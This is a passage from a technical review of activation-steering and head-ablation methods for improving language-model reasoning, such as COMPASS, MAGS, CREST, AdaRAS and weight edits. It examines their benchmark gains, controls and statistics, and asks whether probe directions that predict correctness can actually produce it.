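Dutta and colleagues compared their choice of heads and directions with random ones on MATH-500, using Llama. The unsteered model scored 40.8%, and the full method raised this to 45.0%. Steering eight random heads from the same layer along their own correctness directions gave 41.1%, and steering the selected heads along random directions gave 39.7%.

These controls support the selection method, but they were run with Llama on MATH-500, where the gain was smallest, so there was little gain to explain. The full method solves about 20 more problems than steering random heads. Dutta and colleagues call the random directions actively harmful, but the loss is only five or six problems, which could easily be chance.

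Reducing the number of heads on GSM8K while keeping $\alpha$ fixed lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.7% with eight heads to 81.9% with four, 80.4% with two and 75.1% with one. One head produced more than half of the gain from eight. The total shift was also smaller with one head than with eight, so shifting that head more strongly might have recovered more of the gain.

Reversing the shift lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 46.8% and Qwen's on MATH-500 to 28.0%, well below the unsteered scores, so the direction clearly matters. But a reversed shift would also make "To" less likely and an immediate answer more likely, so the original direction could be improving the models' reasoning or making them write more.

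The baselines in these experiments are a little lower than those in the main results, at 65.0% for Llama on GSM8K and 53.8% for Qwen on MATH-500. Llama's gain on GSM8K is 18.7 points with the lower baseline and 16.9 with the higher one. The grading may explain the difference. The second of its two passes can only change wrong marks to correct ones, so scores from the first pass alone would be lower.

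### Better reasoning or more writing

In one published example, the question is how much milk Mary collects from 30 sheep if half give 1 kg each and the other half give 2 kg each. With the direct prompt, Llama answers 15 kg. The steered model begins with "To find the total milk collected", calculates 15 kg for the first half and 30 kg for the second, and adds them correctly to get 45 kg.

The prompts discourage written working, so the unsteered models score lower than they do when allowed to write out their reasoning. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, Llama scores 83.4% on GSM8K, Qwen 92.3% and Gemma 96.1%. COMPASS beats these scores only for Llama, by about four problems out of 1,319. Compared with chain-of-thought prompting, COMPASS also does slightly better for Llama on SVAMP (85.7% against 85.0%) and slightly worse on MATH-500 (45.2% against 47.0%). If steering improved the reasoning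 itself, we would expect it to beat a good prompt more often.

Dutta and colleagues similarly say that steering makes the model start deriving an answer instead of stating one, and that the model stops once it has derived enough. They present the method as a way to elicit reasoning, and emphasise that it needs 20% to 70% fewer tokens than chain-of-thought prompting. Some of this saving may come from the steered model's prompt, which still asks for a direct answer, while Llama's chain-of-thought prompt asks for headed steps on harder problems and a fixed closing sentence. A prompt that asked for brief working would be a fairer comparison.

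They also stress that COMPASS receives only answers labelled correct or incorrect, never examples of reasoning. But correct answers to these prompts are probably more likely to contain working, which often begins with "To". Heads that make the model start writing steps would then score higher.

Other studies also show how much can depend on the first token. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) found that models often write out their steps, and get the right answer, if they start from one of their less likely first tokens. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector mainly made the model begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters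 of the vector's gain. COMPASS's controls do not include this kind of test.

The first token can also affect what a model writes much later. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed only that word to "To", and kept the next 199 tokens. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model then went on to write an average of 483 tokens instead of 1,019, while its accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.7%. "To" shortens reasoning in these models, so its effect depends on what the model would otherwise have written.

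He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, steered only at the first generated token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and strengthened a feature associated with chain-of-thought prompts. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for chain-of-thought prompting. The model's unsteered answers averaged 17 tokens, whereas those in the COMPASS experiments averaged 93, another sign that many of the COMPASS answers already included step-by-step working.

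They also steered models that had a chain-of-thought prompt, which is a better test of whether steering improves reasoning. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by nearly 5 points in two of the six models and changed by less than 1.5 points in the other four. In some models, steering may therefore do more than get the model to start writing out steps, but this extra effect is much smaller than the gain over direct answers. The same test with COMPASS would show how much of its gain remains when the model already writes out steps.

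### Attribution on other tasks

Direct logit attribution, which scores heads by their direct contribution to a token, also works on a very different problem, conflicting instructions. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt that conflicted with the user's request, for example by asking for at least ten sentences when the user wanted fewer than five. They selected the heads through which the user's instruction contributed more to the first token than the system prompt did. In those heads, they strengthened the system prompt's contribution and weakened the user instruction's.

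Averaged over four versions of the test, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 8% of the time without steering and 82% with the selected heads steered. Steering a random half of the heads gave 62%, and steering only the rejected heads gave 10%. Steering every head gave 83%, but the model produced repetitive text 14 times as often, in 0.29% of cases.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a gradient-based score, which accounts for how later layers process a head's contribution. It worked about as well as direct attribution. A similar score might let COMPASS compare heads at different depths rather than only in the last layers.

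However, a head chosen for its effect on tokens may control only those tokens. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions in which the options A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. After one reassignment, steering raised the model's preference for the old target letter over the old alternative by 3.00 on a logarithmic scale but lowered its preference for the target meaning by 0.33.

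An ITI-style method also followed the letters more than the meaning in all three models tested. On another set of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letters. In the main experiments, which steered the residual stream, the bias toward the old letters appeared mostly in later layers, which is also where COMPASS selects its heads.

### Switching heads off

A researcher can also measure a head's effect by setting its output to zero and running the model again. If $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$, the effect of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

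$$e_l^h(t) = p(t) - p\big(t \mid x_l^h = 0\big).$$

A positive value means the head makes the token more likely. Unlike COMPASS's score, this measurement includes everything that later layers do with the head's output, but it takes much more computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ranks heads by how much removing each one changes a model's uncertainty on 300 examples. For a model with 1,024 heads, that requires over 300,000 runs.

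Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, used this method to look for heads that cause mistakes in written reasoning. They used tasks that can be made longer without making any single step harder, such as multiplying longer numbers. Most errors were of a few kinds. In the 50-action version of one task, for example, 78.6% of errors came from recalling the wrong name. The researchers then measured each head's effect at the tokens where such errors occur.

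In Qwen2.5-7B, both correct and incorrect predictions depended on a few basic heads in the early layers. Apart from these, the heads that supported correct predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported incorrect ones. On examples the model got wrong, switching off any one of four heads raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6. Three of the four were in the first layer, which COMPASS would never search, because they affect the output through the rest of the network.

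Li, Li and colleagues turned this into a method for correcting reasoning as the model writes. When the model is uncertain about the next token, a small trained model picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method switches them off one at a time and takes a majority vote on the token. Average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 41.7% to 48.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 32.2% to 37.1% for Phi-3, from 37.5% to 43.9% for LLaMA3-8B and from 80.5% to 82.1% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B reached 61.3% when the method was given the exact locations of the errors, which would not be available in practice.

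These models were already writing out their steps, so the gain can't come from switching from direct answers to written steps. It is therefore better evidence of improved reasoning than COMPASS's larger gains. The researchers trained the small model on errors from five of the seven tasks, but Qwen2.5-7B also improved on the other two, from 52.0% to 56.0% and from 41.1% to 46.0%. Each task has only about 100 problems, so the gains on single tasks are uncertain. The method removes a head's output instead of shifting it, so the results don't show whether shifting it along a correctness direction can have the same effect.

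Switching a head off can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the fall in the correct token's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found compensation in several families of models, though it varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the normalisation step, which rescales what remains in the residual stream.

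Removing a head can also break a model in ways that have little to do with the task. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off one selected head in a 7-billion-parameter model cut accuracy on GSM8K from 68.8% to 1.4%. But switching off one of three randomly chosen early heads also lowered accuracy by 45 points, and the paper draws no conclusion about what the selected head does. By contrast, *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that removing 128 of a reasoning model's 1,920 heads did not significantly change its accuracy on mathematics problems.

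A comparison with random heads is therefore as important here as it is for COMPASS. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) includes one for models that answer questions about where objects are in a picture. Steering heads identified as causally important raised accuracy by 7.9 points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, and steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce these gains. The causally important heads also affected answers to general questions about images more than random heads did, so steering a head with a strong effect on one task can be risky on others.

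## Corrections that depend on the current activation

ITI adds the same vector to a head at every token. This suits properties the whole text should have, such as tone. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues argue that it works poorly for reasoning, because a solution can be sound for many steps before one goes wrong, and a constant shift disturbs the sound steps without necessarily preventing the error.

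Even a mediocre detector can make a harmful shift useful by limiting when it is applied, because correct steps are much more common than incorrect ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one wrong 3% of the time, so 74% of its solutions are correct. A constant shift that fixes a third of the incorrect steps but breaks 2% of the correct ones would raise the error rate per step to 3.9% and lower accuracy to 67%. If a detector applied the same shift to only half of the incorrect steps and 5% of the correct ones, the error rate would fall to 2.6% and accuracy would rise to 77%.

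### Removing the error component

The method that Li, Guruprasad and colleagues propose, Manifold-Guided Attention Steering (MAGS), acts on the head output $x$ at the same point as ITI. It replaces the addition with a projection, which removes part of the activation. The researcher prepares each head as follows:

1. For each problem $i$, average the head's outputs over all tokens of the incorrect traces, do the same for the correct ones, and subtract: $\delta_i = \mu_{\text{wrong},i} - \mu_{\text{right},i}$. This vector points towards errors, so its sign is the opposite of ITI's.
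2. Stack the differences from $N$ problems as the rows of a matrix $D$ and compute its singular value decomposition, $D = U\Sigma V^\top$. The first $k$ columns of $V$ are the perpendicular directions that account for most of the squared length of the differences. They become the rows of a matrix $B$.
3. Average the head's outputs over all tokens of all correct traces, which gives the correct mean $\mu_c$.
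4. Score every token of the correct traces by its squared distance from $\mu_c$ along the error directions, and set a threshold $\tau$ at a chosen percentile of these scores.

The score is

$$s(x) = \lVert B(x-\mu_c)\rVert^2,$$

and during generation the head output becomes

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} x - \alpha B^\top B\,(x-\mu_c) & \text{if } s(x) > \tau,\\ x & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

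Suppose a head's output is $(3,1,2)$, the correct mean is $(1,1,1)$ and the only error direction is $(1,0,0)$. The output differs from the mean by $(2,0,1)$. Only the first coordinate lies along the error direction, so the score is $2^2 = 4$. If the threshold is 1, the correction applies. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it removes half of the error component, which gives $(2,1,2)$. The third coordinate also differs from the mean, but it stays at 2 because it isn't part of the error direction.

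A constant shift of $(-1,0,0)$ would have the same effect on this output. But it would also move $(1,1,2)$, which has no error component, to $(0,1,2)$, whereas MAGS leaves that output unchanged. The projection also prevents the correction from moving the output past the correct mean along an error direction, even at $\alpha = 1$, while ITI's original settings moved activations several times the distance between the class means.

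MAGS steers only one or three heads in the reported search, compared with ITI's 48. It picks the heads whose average score over a trace best separates correct traces from incorrect ones on held-out problems. This adds little computation, since each head needs only a few products with vectors of about 128 numbers.

A single correction can have a lasting influence, because later tokens can attend to the altered position. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues examined this in two problems by running Gemma on the same text with and without corrections. After the first correction, heads in a later layer attended more to certain tokens for the rest of the solution. Two examples are not enough to show that the extra attention helped.

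### What the trigger detects

The threshold $\tau$ limits how often MAGS disturbs sound steps, but can't prevent it entirely. The paper doesn't give the percentile used for $\tau$, but if it were the 95th, a head would by definition trigger at 5% of the tokens in the correct training traces, or about 15 times in a 300-token solution.

The score also ignores which side of the mean an output is on. In the example above, $(-1,1,2)$ lies two units from the mean, on the side away from the errors. It gets the same score of 4, and the correction moves it to $(0,1,2)$, which is closer to the errors. MAGS therefore makes a head behave more like it does in an average correct trace, which doesn't always move it away from mistakes.

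The decomposition has a similar weakness, because squaring the differences discards their signs. Suppose the differences for four problems are $(3,1)$, $(-3,1)$, $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The second coordinate is always higher in the incorrect traces, and the mean difference is $(0,1)$. But the first coordinate contributes 36 to the total squared length and the second only 4, so the leading direction is $(1,0)$, even though the errors have no consistent sign along it. With at most eight traces per problem, the averages are also noisy, and some of the error directions may reflect ordinary variation between attempts.

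Comparing attempts at the same problem removes topic from the differences, but topic can still affect the trigger. There are no other attempts at a new problem, so MAGS compares the activation with the mean over all problems. A sound solution to an unusual problem could be far from that mean.

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues tested the score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30% of the problems held out. They used each trace's highest score at a given head to predict whether the answer was wrong. A minority of heads had an AUROC above 0.65, meaning an incorrect trace outscored a correct one about two times in three. This signal is real but modest. The test also used only one score per trace, so it doesn't establish that the score rises at the step where the mistake happens, which the method relies on.

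They also plotted the average path of the activations along the error directions. Without steering, the path drifted away from the region typical of correct traces. MAGS brought it back, while ITI's path ended far outside that region. This is weak evidence for MAGS because the plot uses the directions that MAGS is designed to correct. Any projection onto the correct mean would look good on this plot, whether or not it improved the answers.

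### Results with MAGS

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and the last column converts the change in accuracy into a number of problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Without steering (% correct) | With MAGS (% correct) | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | MATH-500 | 47.8 | 53.0 [48.6–57.4] | +26 of 500 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 86.0 | 86.7 [84.8–88.6] | +9 of 1,319 |
| Llama | HumanEval | 56.1 | 60.4 [52.4–67.7] | +7 of 164 |
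| Llama | MBPP | 56.2 | 57.4 [52.7–62.1] | +5 of 427 |
| Gemma | MATH-500 | 61.4 | 64.8 [60.6–69.0] | +17 of 500 |
| Gemma | GSM8K | 89.9 | 91.3 [89.8–92.8] | +18 of 1,319 |
| Gemma | HumanEval | 56.0 | 60.4 [52.4–67.7] | +7 of 164 |
| Gemma | MBPP | 58.7 | 60.4 [55.7–64.9] | +7 of 427 |

Every interval overlaps with the one for the unsteered model, but as with ITI, this doesn't show whether the gains are real. Llama's gain of 26 correct answers on MATH-500 exceeds two standard errors if fewer than 169 of the 500 results changed, which is quite likely. A gain of 7 on HumanEval exceeds two standard errors only if at most 12 results changed. All eight scores rose, which would happen only about once in 256 times if MAGS had no effect.

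However, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues searched for settings on MATH-500 itself, and 53.0% is the best result of that search. With three heads, Llama scored 50.2% at $\alpha = 0.3$, 49.8% at 0.5, 49.2% at 0.7 and 53.0% at 1. With one head, it scored the same as with three at 0.7 and 1, perhaps because the second and third heads hardly ever triggered. If so, the two results of 53.0% aren't independent evidence. The average of the six scores is 50.7%, about 3 points above the unsteered model, compared with 5 for the best result. If the other benchmarks' settings came from similar searches, all eight gains are probably somewhat too large.

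In the same search, ITI's scores varied much more across settings than those of MAGS, but ITI's low scores came only from its strongest shifts. At strengths of 1 or below, its scores varied by 2.6 points, compared with 3.8 for MAGS. The built-in limit on the correction in MAGS is still a practical advantage, because a poor choice of $\alpha$ does less harm.

MAGS has no clear lead over constant shifts on mathematics with Gemma. It scored 64.8% on MATH-500 to ITI's 64.6%, a difference of one problem, and both scored 91.3% on GSM8K. With Llama, Angular Steering, which rotates activations by a fixed angle, was the closest competitor. It scored 50.6% on MATH-500, 12 problems behind MAGS, and 59.1% on HumanEval, 2 problems behind. The most convincing difference is on HumanEval with Gemma, where MAGS solved 7 more problems than the unsteered model and ITI solved 16 fewer.

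It's hard to tell which part of MAGS prevents such a loss. Compared with ITI, it uses different directions, a projection, a threshold and far fewer heads. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues didn't test the projection without the threshold, or a constant shift with the threshold. Steering one head instead of 48 might account for much of the difference.

They also compared the fluency of the outputs using perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. MAGS left Llama's perplexity almost unchanged on all four benchmarks. They report that constant methods generally raise perplexity, but ITI raised it in four of the eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four.

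On the molecule task, 57.8% of ITI's molecules were valid, compared with 54.8% of MAGS's, but with 500 molecules per method this gap could be chance. MAGS's molecules had a better average binding score of −7.54, compared with −7.20 for ITI and −7.36 without steering (lower is better). A variant of MAGS that computed separate error directions for validity and binding, and steered separate heads for each, reached the same validity and a binding score of −7.56, so separating the two goals made practically no difference.

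### Removing the component for checking and backtracking

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a projection, but for a different purpose. Reasoning models write long traces in which they often stop to check their work or try another approach. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suspected that much of this is redundant and developed a method, CREST, to suppress it. Their contrast set separates steps by kind rather than traces by correctness, so it requires no grading.

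They split each trace at blank lines and searched every step for ten phrases, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "hold on". Steps containing any of these were labelled non-linear, and the rest linear, meaning step-by-step reasoning. They then trained a linear probe on each head's output at the end of the step. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, probes on some heads were more than 85% accurate, while probes on randomly chosen tokens were close to chance. The accuracy partly reflects the labelling, since a probe would do very well on a head that merely attends back to the word "Wait".

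Unlike many heads in earlier experiments, these heads influenced the text. In a first test, Zhang, Wu and colleagues took the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes and subtracted from each head's output a multiple of its average output over the non-linear steps. On one problem about polar coordinates, this shortened the solution from 17 steps to 12, and adding the vector instead lengthened it to 45. The answer was correct each time. Over 100 problems, steering the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes barely changed the number of steps.

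The final method removes the component along the vector $v$, scaled to length 1, and then restores the original length of the head output:

$$r = x - (x \cdot v)\,v, \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\,r.$$

For example, if $x = (3,4)$ and $v = (1,0)$, removing the component along $v$ leaves $(0,4)$. The original vector had length 5, so CREST stretches the result to $(0,5)$. This method has no strength parameter to tune, and keeping the length constant guards against unusually large or small activations. However, the stretching also increases the second coordinate by a quarter, even though $v$ has no component along it. MAGS leaves such coordinates unchanged.

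CREST makes this correction at the end of every step, with no threshold. The size of the correction depends on the activation, but CREST doesn't check whether the model is about to backtrack or whether backtracking would help. An output of $(-3,4)$, which points away from non-linear reasoning, also becomes $(0,5)$.

Another problem is that CREST computes $v$ from the average over non-linear steps, not from the difference between the non-linear and linear averages, so $v$ also contains whatever the two kinds of step have in common. Suppose linear steps average $(4,1)$ and non-linear steps average $(4,3)$. The averages differ only in the second coordinate, but $v$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Removing the component along $v$ from an average linear step and restoring the original length gives about $(2.5, -3.3)$, which resembles neither kind of step. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also filter each vector, keeping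 only the part along the directions in which the layer's activations vary most. This may remove some of what the two kinds of step have in common, but it isn't designed to.

### Fewer tokens, similar accuracy

The only remaining setting is the share of heads to steer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues chose about 38% after comparing results on 2022 to 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and used this share on every task. In the table, AMC23 is a set of easier competition problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-D consists of graduate-level science questions. R1 stands for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

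| Model | Benchmark | Without CREST (% correct) | With CREST (% correct) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | AMC23 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 8,951 → 5,584 |
| R1-1.5B | MATH-500 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 5,497 → 4,106 |
| R1-1.5B | AIME 2022–24 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 17,034 → 13,388 |
| R1-7B | AMC23 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 5,912 → 3,937 |
| R1-7B | MATH-500 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 4,020 → 2,661 |
| R1-7B | AIME 2022–24 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 13,709 → 9,488 |
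| R1-32B | AIME 2022–25 | 62.2 | 63.0 | 11,823 → 9,903 |
| R1-32B | LiveCodeBench | 56.3 | 59.3 | 10,830 → 9,541 |
| R1-32B | GPQA-D | 32.3 | 40.9 | 7,600 → 6,627 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2022–25 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 15,456 → 14,135 |
| Qwen3-30B | LiveCodeBench | 66.5 | 73.1 | 15,307 → 15,317 |
| Qwen3-30B | GPQA-D | 70.2 | 70.2 | 7,013 → 6,592 |

The largest gain was 17.5 points on AMC23, with 37.6% fewer tokens. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the small model solved seven more problems, going from 29 to 36. It picked its tokens partly at random, so a second run could easily differ by a few problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained two problems on the same set.

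Two tables give inconsistent results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. Its score rises from 20.0% to 30.0% in one and from 17.0% to 20.3% in the other. The reduction in tokens also differs, at 30.5% and 22.5%. The set has only 30 problems, so the larger gain amounts to three problems and the smaller to about one.

For the larger models, accuracy on mathematics mostly stays level, and the benefit is shorter traces. Token savings are largest for the R1 models, at up to a third, and smaller for Qwen3-30B, at 8.5% on AIME problems and none on LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS-20B gained 6.7 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to two problems, and used 23% fewer tokens.

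R1-32B's gain on GPQA-D is larger, about 17 of 198 questions. But its score without steering was only about 7 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and less than half of Qwen3-30B's. Something other than weak reasoning, perhaps its answer format, may have lowered that score.

Shorter traces may also raise accuracy because more of them reach an answer before the token limit, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues set at 32,768. On the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the longest fifth of the small model's traces exceeded 27,260 tokens without steering and 18,372 with it. The researchers note that traces that hit the limit usually consist of repetition.

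A simpler way to suppress backtracking is to make words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" less likely in the output. With R1-7B, this penalty matched CREST's accuracy on MATH-500 and the older AIME problems, and solved one fewer problem on AMC23. It used 17% to 41% more tokens than CREST on these sets, and scored 33.3% on AIME 2025, compared with CREST's 43.3%. CREST therefore seems to do more than suppress particular words. On MATH-500 with the small model, though, Dynasor, which stops early once the model's answer has settled, beat CREST on both accuracy (89.0%) and token use (3,267).

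### A trigger that reads only the prompt

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRAS, which decides once per problem whether to steer. A classifier uses activations from the prompt to predict whether the model will fail, with an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME problems. If it predicts failure, AdaRAS adds a fixed vector at every token. Otherwise, it does nothing. Since the classifier uses only the prompt, it can't detect a particular mistake.

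AdaRAS steers individual MLP neurons instead of attention heads. Its steering vector comes from the mean difference in activations between correct and incorrect traces for the same problem. Dong, Yan and colleagues keep only the neurons whose average activation is positive in one group and negative in the other, and steer those with the largest differences. Steering about 50 neurons, 0.03% of the total, worked best.

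Accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME 2025. These sets have only 23 and 22 problems once those used to find the neurons are removed, so each gain is three problems. Without the trigger, the scores were 56.5% and 45.5%, so the trigger added one problem on the first set and two on the second. Steering random neurons lowered both scores by three problems. On a larger set of AIME problems, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.7% for the same model and from 68.7% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B. These gains, about 8 and 12 problems out of 150, are better evidence that the neurons matter, but Dong, Yan and colleagues report the trigger's contribution only for the two small sets.

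They also tried choosing neurons by a probe's weights and steering them without a trigger. The model then solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. On AMC-12, another competition set, accuracy was 73.6%, against 70.3% for AdaRAS. The results are too mixed and the sets too small to favour either way of choosing neurons.

### A weight edit that works like steering

Editing a model's weights can also make a correction vary with the activation, without extra code running during generation. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), MIT researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had been repeating the same few lines until it ran out of tokens, and the edit prevented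 many of these loops.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gives formulas for the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that loops. It then scaled the difference between the two groups' average residual streams to length 1 to get a loop direction $u$. This is an ordinary mean-difference direction from a very small contrast set.

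Astra then changed the last matrix of the MLP in two layers. At each token, the MLP has a list of hidden activations $h_j$. It multiplies each by a fixed vector $w_j$, a column of the matrix, and adds the results to the residual stream. Astra replaced selected columns with

$$w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer adds anything along $u$. Astra used $\alpha = 6$ on 64 columns in each layer. A column that used to add 0.1 along the loop direction for each unit of activation now adds −0.5, so it pushes the model out of loops.

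All the changes lie along $u$, so their combined effect at a token with hidden activations $h$ is to add

$$(v \cdot h)\,u, \qquad v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j),$$

with $v_j = 0$ for the columns left alone. ITI adds a fixed multiple of its direction, whereas here the multiple depends on $h$ and changes from token to token. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, accordingly describe the edit as a special case of activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that is linear in the current activations. They improved on it by training the vector that sets the strength.

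Barry chose this vector by optimisation instead. He labelled tokens from the model's own traces as looping or productive, then looked for a $v$ that makes $v \cdot h$ clearly negative at looping tokens and close to zero at productive ones, while changing as few columns as possible. Like the threshold in MAGS, this is meant to correct the model only when something has gone wrong. The model scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with eight columns changed per layer. Astra's edit changed eight times as many and scored 50.9% in the same tests.

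Part of MAGS could be stored in the weights in the same way. With one error direction $b$ and no threshold, the head's contribution to the residual stream is

$$Q\big(x - \alpha\,b\,b^\top(x-\mu_c)\big) = Q\,(I - \alpha\,b\,b^\top)\,x + \alpha\,(b \cdot \mu_c)\,Q\,b.$$

The first term is the head output multiplied by an edited output projection, and the second is a constant that can be added to a bias. Only the threshold requires a check at every token. CREST's correction can't be stored this way, because restoring the length isn't a linear operation.

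Barry reports that 93% of the original model's answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 33% after Astra's edit, so the large gain on MATH-500 doesn't mean that the edited model reasons better at each step. Astra couldn't meaningfully improve mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

Preventing loops may not require a variable strength either. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the Qwen3.5-0.8B weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers. The changes acted almost like constants because they were concentrated in parts of the first three layers that hardly vary from token to token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model's residual stream matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those parts.

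With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's trained edits reached 39.5% on MATH-500, compared with 6.7% for Astra's edit. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit reached 52.1%, compared with about 45.6% for Syed's. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's largest edit raised accuracy to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens, so the two edits probably prevent different failures.

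## Whether a direction that predicts correctness can produce it

Steering along a correctness direction is based on the assumption that the model uses a direction that separates the activations of correct and incorrect reasoning to produce its answers. Several studies from 2026 tested this assumption, or a similar one, in arithmetic, medicine and factual questions. Their probes usually detected errors or falsehoods better than chance, but steering corrected few or none of them.

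### How prediction and control can come apart

Let $x$ be a head output, $u$ a direction of length 1, and $M(x)$ the model's logit for the right next token minus its logit for a wrong one. A small shift of length $a$ changes this margin by about

$$M(x + a u) - M(x) \approx a\, g \cdot u, \qquad g = \nabla_x M(x).$$

How well $u$ separates the two classes depends on a different quantity,

$$\frac{u \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}},$$

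which is the distance between the class means along $u$ divided by the spread within each class. The mean difference $\delta$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ come from recorded activations and their labels, whereas the gradient $g$ depends on the layers after the head. Training a probe doesn't involve $g$ at all. If $g \cdot u$ is zero, the probe can be perfect and a small shift will still do nothing.

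EleutherAI avoids this problem in its argument for the mean difference by assuming that the model computes its own measure of the property from the activation. That is plausible for the truth of a simple statement but less so for correct reasoning, because a model that detects an error still has to find the right step.

A correctness signal may also be a by-product of the reasoning, with no effect on the answer. For example, a head might attend to hesitant phrases the model has already written, which tend to come before wrong answers. Shifting that head's output doesn't change those phrases or correct the faulty arithmetic. Even when a signal forms before the mistake, shifting it has no effect if later layers compensate for the change or don't use the signal. Pooled contrast sets also encourage directions that mostly track difficulty or length. Steering along one of these may only make the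 model treat a hard problem like an easy one.

The size of the shift matters too, because $g$ describes only small changes around the current activation. The model may respond quite differently to shifts as large as ITI's.

For reasoning, perhaps the most serious difficulty is that mistakes differ from problem to problem. Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first falls when a solution has gone wrong, and the second raises or lowers the next digit. Correct solutions average $(1,0)$. Half of the incorrect ones average $(0,1)$, which makes the digit too high, and the other half average $(0,-1)$, which makes it too low. The difference between the correct and incorrect means is $(1,0)$, and a probe on the first number detects both kinds of error. Shifting by $(1,0)$ moves the errors to $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which the probe classifies as correct, but the model still writes the same wrong digits.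 A shift of $(0,-1)$ would correct the first kind of error but worsen the second, so no constant vector can correct both.

### What the probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for features that a truth probe relies on but that don't drive the model's answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the residual stream at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each one. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would produce about 2.

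Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of the statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones did.

The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half: 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The first ranking also doesn't account for how active each feature is, and removing a feature that is hardly active has little effect. Removing features chosen with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of the answers. So a probe's raw weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, but some of the features the probe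 relied on do affect the answers.

Removing 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy didn't improve. These features seem to control a general tendency to say "True", which is easier to shift than the correctness of individual answers.

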